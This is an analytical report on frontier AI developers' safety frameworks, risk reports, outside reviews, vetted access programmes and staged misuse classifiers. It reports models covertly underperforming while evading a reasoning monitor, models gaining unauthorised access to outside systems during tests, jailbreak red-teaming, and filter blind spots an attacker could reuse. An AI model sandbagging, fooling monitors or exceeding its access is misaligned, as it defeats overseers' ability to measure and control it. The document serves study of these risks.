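| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
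| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Has enough trust, access and skill at subterfuge for sabotage that could lead to catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
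| Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically and publish reviewed reports | A strong argument that no user, insider or model is likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to name safeguards it already has. For more capable models, it no longer lists controls in advance, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. The industry-wide argument about sabotage can be simple at first and rest mainly on what the models are unable to do. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects the argument to need restrictions on the models' access, monitoring inside the company, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage.

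The fourth threshold has been especially hard to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Because the definition is meant to identify the start of a runaway process, a laboratory can remain below the threshold while AI does much of its research.

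The duty to report applies almost uniformly. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each danger, it must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For a risky internal model, it must do so within 30 days of recognising the danger.

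Whether stricter procedures apply still depends largely on how a model or report is classified. A report must undergo outside review if it covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review of any report. The board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also promises to delay developing a model past the research threshold if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

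### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Version 3 required Anthropic to report more but weakened its duty to stop. Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about it because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they thought made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading developer considered the danger serious. It would not have the same effect if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptable and then defended going ahead.

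Williams and Freund found the old commitment weaker than it looked, however. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to apply when any developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and using the exception. They also valued the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before the public uses them.

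The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to read borderline evidence as a pass, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very expensive security or a halt to development. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a penalty for flagging a model lowers a test's sensitivity when the testers bear it. Version 3 removes much of that penalty and should make candid reports easier to write. But a flag that leads only to a report prevents less harm than one that leads to stronger safeguards, and how much less depends on whether anyone outside the company acts on what it publishes.

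Outsiders have limited means of checking Anthropic's safety work. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own safety goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest commitments it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will now copy the retreat without adding the reports.

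The argument continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly safety measures Anthropic had taken anyway, including strong biological safeguards. Those measures are evidence of the company's intentions, but Calvin's complaint was about what the company is bound to do when safety becomes more expensive than it would like.

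The case for flexibility is strongest where nobody knows how to write the rule. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to. If so, a fixed threshold for misalignment would be arbitrary. Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence behind their judgements so that outsiders can develop standards from it.

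### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly stronger overall. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. A safeguard meant to cover everyone can fail unnoticed for a long time, so a developer has to test the safeguard as well as the model.

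Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument on misalignment from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do harm without being caught. Anthropic then divides misalignment into what it knows about and what it might have missed. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. It thinks severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely, and gives four grounds:

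- experience with its earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- experiments in which it deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, which make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the particular training that these models received, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- its alignment assessment of the models, which makes it "unlikely".

None of these grounds is meant to be conclusive on its own, and they may share a weakness. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, the assessment and its predecessors' good record are both less informative.

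Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, and Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from it is low. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment or from misalignment it knows about, but would be only "somewhat likely" to do so if misalignment were pervasive and unknown. Its remaining claims are that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

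The conclusion that risk is low depends heavily on the first claim, that the models are not good enough at covert harm to cause a global catastrophe. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, both invented figures, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and gets past the controls would be 0.8%. Without the first claim, that would be far too high a risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists as limitations that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

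### METR's review

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR was much less satisfied with the evidence about the models' intentions, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose. METR accepted the report's conclusion about risk mostly because of what it already believed about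 the models.

A low risk that depends on limited capability will not last if capability keeps growing. Each new generation of models makes it harder to argue that capability is limited, and the case for low risk must then rest on monitoring and alignment evidence, which METR found weaker. Earlier in the year, Claude models had already gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. Some safety researchers propose that developers guard every sufficiently capable model as if it might be misaligned, whatever its evaluations show.

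Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review began before Anthropic announced closer, employee-like access for outside evaluators.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from models up to Opus 4.6 as very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a rule-out standard requires the developer to show that it was.

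### Thresholds and delays in November 2026

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Still, Anthropic and METR disagreed about the threshold even after Anthropic had shared private data with METR, which shows how far informed readers can differ.

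The public can judge this dispute only in part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Closer access therefore improved the outside check but did not produce a test that could settle the question.

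On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was a higher standard of safety.

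Anthropic had also held back models that it had already trained. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause in releases lasts until the filters improve. The six-week delay applies to training, although Johnson's article describes it as a delay to release. Anthropic had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

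The two delays followed different rules. Anthropic postponed training as a precaution for the whole next generation, without a flag on any particular model. It paused releases because its safeguards had failed a test. That pause was close to the if-then logic of 2023, because the models had become more capable before the matching protection was ready.

Version 3 did not require Anthropic to take either step to keep to its own fixed plans, though the company had made clear in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It can also end a voluntary delay at any time. Amodei said the company might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision with the people who lose out by waiting.

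Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay instead proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. One option would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. All frontier developers would face the rule that Anthropic had stopped imposing on itself unilaterally, and none could waive it on the grounds that a competitor had moved ahead.

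## OpenAI's capability levels and lighter safeguards for vetted users

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates each model by its dangerous abilities, much as Anthropic does, and also applies lighter safeguards to vetted users. For example, a security researcher who has proved their identity can get help that anonymous users of the same model cannot.

The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two thresholds:

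| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal |
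| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI describes High capabilities as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capabilities as opening new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do damage before any customer uses it.

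According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity probably requires these and also protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The framework did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a model rated Critical.

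OpenAI, like Anthropic, judges its own models. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### High ratings without proof

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had applied the same rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

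The September 2026 models show how OpenAI makes such a decision. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack. The threshold for three of the tests is based on the score that only the best fifth of human experts reached, and the threshold for the tacit-knowledge test is based on the experts' most common answers. The table gives percentages, and the bracketed figures for Astra count every refusal as correct.

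| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31 | 55.8 (63.1) | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 (45.4) | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80 | 63.3 (90.0) | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 (63.5) | 45.3 | 38.6 |

A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and an attacker may find a way to get it. If refusals are counted as correct for this reason, Astra passes the threshold on tacit knowledge, which means it passes three tests instead of two. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with real novices might change that conclusion. It also treated Sol and Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, as High, although each passed only two tests on the published figures.

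OpenAI also used its tests for the High level to decide which models to test for the Critical level. It did not test Luna for Critical biological abilities, because Luna had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every High test. Astra and GPT-6 Sol took four Critical tests and fell short on all of them. Skipping the Critical tests saves effort but assumes that a model will not acquire the more dangerous skills without the simpler ones.

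Tests can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model tries its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. This makes the precautionary High rating easier to defend and Astra's scores below Critical in biology less reassuring.

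### The first Critical model

OpenAI has applied the rule-out standard to the Critical level too. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

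More testing supported the suspicion. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours against the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the company released the model two days later.

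Irregular, an outside security company, got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own test, OpenAI had let the model run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference. The longer test is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

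OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after models it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Astra's probable Critical rating added to the pressure. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

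OpenAI's internal safeguards are nearly uniform within the Critical tier. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. After 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, regardless of whether the task looked dangerous.

Models with the same rating can differ in how well they resist attack. OpenAI treats Astra, Sol and Luna all as High in biology. In a test without their filters, Astra refused 98.2% of requests for severe biological harm that OpenAI had disguised to get past refusals. Sol refused 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. All three did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 10.3%, though OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to beat earlier models. The filters stop many attempts that the models would not, but an attacker who can choose between three models with similar knowledge will start with the one that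 refuses least often.

OpenAI has kept the same three categories for its newest models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity and for the High level in self-improvement. In August, OpenAI had promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models could do.

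### Access for security researchers

Cyber defenders often need the same help as attackers. Someone who finds a possible flaw in a program may have to write a working attack, called a proof of concept, to learn whether the flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. A filter cannot determine from the request alone whether the person will report the flaw or use it. Blocking all such requests would protect software from some attackers but slow its defenders.

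OpenAI's answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it launched in February 2026 and now also calls Daybreak. It began with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who do more to show they are legitimate defenders. The programme now has two named tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

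Individual applicants show a government identity document and go through a "know your customer" check, like those banks run on new clients. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one go back to standard access. Organisations fill in an OpenAI form with their identity, main contact and planned use of the programme. Their answers and assurances become part of their contract. Participants have included US Bank and the security companies Zscaler and SpecterOps.

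Astra will do much more for vetted users. With standard access, it completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that required a proof of concept, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

Daybreak Blue keeps some limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the tier's purpose. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. It also gave a small group of testers advanced access to Astra before it expanded Daybreak Blue.

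OpenAI can also tighten safeguards when an account's behaviour looks risky. It can switch the model to a setting that refuses most requests with both offensive and defensive uses, add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. Most users therefore face stricter safeguards than vetted users but lighter ones than users whose behaviour looks risky.

A similar programme for biology is open only to organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and reviews its intended use before relaxing the limits on research that could also help someone make a weapon. This is stricter than the cyber programme, which individuals can join. The difference makes sense if legitimate laboratory work usually takes place in institutions, while many skilled security researchers work alone.

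### What vetting can detect

An identity check does not reveal what a user intends, and someone with a clean record and a genuine job can still mean harm. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that an earlier OpenAI scheme, which verified organisations that used its models through software, did not verify each individual user. She thought that preventing misuse would also require profiling how users behave.

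Identity checks can still deter people. An attacker who has shown a passport is easier to trace, and someone OpenAI has banned cannot return simply by opening an account with a new email address. The checks work best against casual offenders and less well against criminal groups with forged documents or governments that can issue real ones.

In the terms used so far, a false negative is a dangerous person who gets trusted access, and a false positive is an honest person who does not. Suppose 10,000 people want advanced cyber help and 1% of them mean harm (all the figures in this example are invented). Vetting admits 60% of the honest ones, because the rest fail a check or never apply, and 5% of the dangerous ones:

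| | Dangerous | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on standard access | 95 | 3,960 | 4,055 |
| Given trusted access | 5 | 5,940 | 5,945 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Vetting lowers the share of dangerous users from one in 100 to about one in 1,200 among those with trusted access, but about 98% of the people it keeps out are honest. Here, trusted access does more good than harm if the harm a dangerous user could do with the extra help is less than about 1,200 times the benefit to an honest user.

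If thieves take over one in 500 of the honest members' accounts, 12 more dangerous people get in, more than twice as many as got through the vetting, and the break-even figure falls from about 1,200 to 350. A hardware key helps because a thief who has only the password cannot log in, while a better identity check would not, since the accounts belong to people who passed it honestly. Protection against stolen passwords is the best argument for OpenAI's passkey rule, although the rule also shuts out honest members who do not get a key.

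Insiders are harder to stop because an employee who attacks a system without permission has a genuine identity, a real job and valid credentials. When OpenAI approves a bank, it relies partly on the bank to choose which employees get access and to notice if one misuses it. The threats OpenAI describes include stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved purpose. Only monitoring after approval can catch a trusted user who does this, which is a reason to keep some safeguards on everyone.

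The burden on honest users is harder to measure, because nobody records the flaws that a defender would have found with better access. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work unrelated to security. It also restricts access in places it considers high-risk, which excludes honest researchers who live there. Tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, give a rough measure of how stricter safeguards affect ordinary requests. The safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

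Anthropic has distinguished more sharply between general users and selected partners. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards against cyber misuse, and supplied Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards to selected partners. A short list of partners gives attackers few accounts to steal, but it excludes nearly all honest defenders, including small organisations that may need help most. An attacker who did steal a partner's account would also have access to a model without Fable 5's cyber safeguards to limit the damage.

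OpenAI's graded approach admits more people than a short list of partners would, and keeps more limits on each of them. A short list is safer if a single misuse could be catastrophic, provided the partners guard their access well. But if the main danger is that many ordinary systems stay unpatched, wider access with some filters will probably protect more people. OpenAI has also used separate models. Earlier in 2026, it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security work, to participants in its programme and to government evaluators in the United States and Britain.

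### The same model in different tiers

A model's tier depends on which company rates it. METR compared published safety policies and found that most developers cover similar dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but define the thresholds differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on cybersecurity. Astra is Critical under OpenAI's framework, a level that requires safeguards even during development. None of the four thresholds in Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks by users. Anthropic might count Astra's skills towards its threshold for sabotage by the model itself, but that is a different danger and leads mainly to a report. Anthropic does restrict cyber abilities in practice, as it did with Mythos 5, but without a threshold for them, outsiders cannot use the policy to predict when the restrictions will apply.

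The companies also measure automated research differently. Doubling the pace of AI progress can be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, while the definition of OpenAI's Critical level mentions a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. If automated research tripled the pace and seemed likely to raise it further, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold but remain below OpenAI's Critical level on that measure.

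OpenAI and Meta describe the danger similarly but measure it against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Suppose a new model gives substantial help with a known weapon, but a rival's public model already gives the same help. OpenAI would still count that help, but Meta might not, because the new model is no longer unique. With Meta's baseline, each release can make the next one look safer. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this, although its framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

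Two companies could also give a model the same rating but protect it differently. The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the safeguards OpenAI lists are examples of how it might meet its commitment to reduce the risk sufficiently. A reader who knows that a model is rated High therefore knows that OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, but not which safeguards it will have.

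The argument for giving developers flexibility is that attacks and defences change faster than a policy can. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI now uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while the model writes an answer, and first deployed them against misuse with GPT-5.6. A fixed list of safeguards from April 2025 could have committed the company to older methods and left out better ones.

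But flexibility also let OpenAI postpone its hardest decision, how to respond to a Critical model, until Astra approached that level. It then had to work out the standard while preparing the model for release, and it launched Astra publicly 27 days after its "cannot rule out" assessment. OpenAI chose substantial safeguards and delayed training to put them in place. A company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to decide that much weaker safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could set a binding minimum for each level, such as monitoring all tool use by a Critical model, and still add newer safeguards as it develops them.

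## Filters that read every message and escalate the suspicious ones

Vetting checks a person once, while a filter can check every message that person sends. Reading every message carefully would cost too much, so some developers combine uniform and stratified checks in a cascade. A cheap filter reads everything, and a more expensive one reads only the messages that the first one flags.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of staged filtering to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. The method's first layer needed little computation and quickly rejected most of the negatives, leaving the remaining computation for the doubtful cases.

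### How a message passes through the stages

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about a toxin. In a typical cascade:

1. A first-stage filter scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score stays below a threshold, the chatbot answers and no other filter reads the exchange.
2. If the score passes the threshold, a larger and more accurate model reads the exchange. The user notices nothing at this point.
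3. If the second stage also flags the exchange, the system blocks it. It may refuse to answer, stop a reply partway or hand the request to a less capable model.
4. The system records the flag, so that staff or a slower, stronger model can review the exchange later and decide whether to act against the account.

The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one uses a little more computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. Missing a harmful message is worse, since no later stage will catch it. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold for flagging low and rely on the second stage to clear the harmless messages.

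*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's first-stage filter determined only whether content was related to biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. Filtering by topic is easier because it doesn't require judging what the user is trying to do, but it sends all biology content, including students' homework, to the second stage.

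### An example with ten million messages

In an example with assumed figures, 10 out of 10 million messages are harmful. The first stage catches 90% of the harmful messages and flags 2% of all traffic, so it passes 200,000 messages to the second stage, nine of them harmful. The second stage catches 90% of the harmful messages it reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Messages the expensive filter reads | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
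|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 0 | 9 | About 200,000 |
| Expensive filter alone | 10,000,000 | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Cascade | 200,000 | About 8 | About 200 |

Only about one in 26 of the messages the cascade blocks is harmful, but a small team could read all 208 in a day. With the expensive filter alone, the team would need to read about 10,000 messages to find nine harmful ones. If the expensive filter costs 100 times as much per message as the cheap one, the cascade also cuts the computing bill by 97%.

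In return, the cascade lets through about one more harmful message. Leaving computing costs aside, having the expensive filter read everything would be better if a harmful message did more than about 11,000 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked request. Help with a biological weapon could easily exceed that ratio. A developer could instead lower the first stage's threshold. If flagging 10% of the traffic raised that stage's sensitivity to 99%, the cascade would block 8.9 harmful messages on average, with about 1,000 false alarms.

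These figures assume that the two stages err independently, which is doubtful for false alarms. The first stage flags harmless messages that look suspicious, such as a nurse's question about poisoning, and the second stage is more likely to be wrong about those too. In the worst case, the first stage flags all 10,000 harmless messages that the second stage would flag if it read every message. The cascade would then use less computing than the second stage alone but block as many harmless messages.

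If both stages miss the same harmful message, the cascade blocks nine of the ten instead of eight, because the second stage's only miss is a message the first stage had already let through. But developers who use the second filter to check the first one's work will not discover this shared blind spot, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

Shared blind spots do more harm when either filter can block a message on its own. Two filters that each catch 90% of harmful messages would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same messages.

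### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a subject. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If each harmful message had an independent 19% chance of getting through, as in the example, the filters would almost certainly catch at least one of 20. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a method that works on one question will probably work on the next.

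*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which used two language models as filters. Either could block an exchange. One read the user's message, and the other read the reply as the chatbot wrote it. The second filter repeatedly estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, so it could stop the reply partway.

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic used a language model to turn the list into training examples, then translated and paraphrased them to add variety. To cover a new danger, it could change the list and retrain the filters.

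Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks they reported got it to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical for general use.

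A later version used smaller models, recalibrated thresholds and a much longer list of permitted content. It blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for a model that relied on its own safety training. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

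Sharma and colleagues tested the later version only with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing provide little evidence about the version that was practical to use. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a programme that paid outsiders to break the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### The two-stage successor

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two filters with a single one that reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, because a reply that looks innocent by itself can be plainly harmful when read with the question. The change roughly halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It also required 50% more compute.

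To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed on about 10% of the traffic. The new system cost less than a fifth as much as the single filter and had about the same rate of vulnerabilities. Updating the second-stage model cut the cost threefold, independently of the cascade. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it still read every message.

The final version therefore uses a linear probe as the first stage. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with one of Google's open models, it needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic than a small separate classifier. The probe also averages its scores over a stretch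 of text so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.

After the probe escalates an exchange, the system computes a final score from the probe's score, weighted 55%, and the second-stage classifier's score, weighted 45%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

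| | First system, prototype | First system, later version | Two-stage successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate filters for messages and replies | The same, with smaller models | Probe on all exchanges, classifier on about 5.5% |
| Testing | More than 3,000 hours of human red-teaming | Automated attacks in the 2025 paper | About 1,736 hours of human red-teaming |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% of requests |
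| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older two-filter system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

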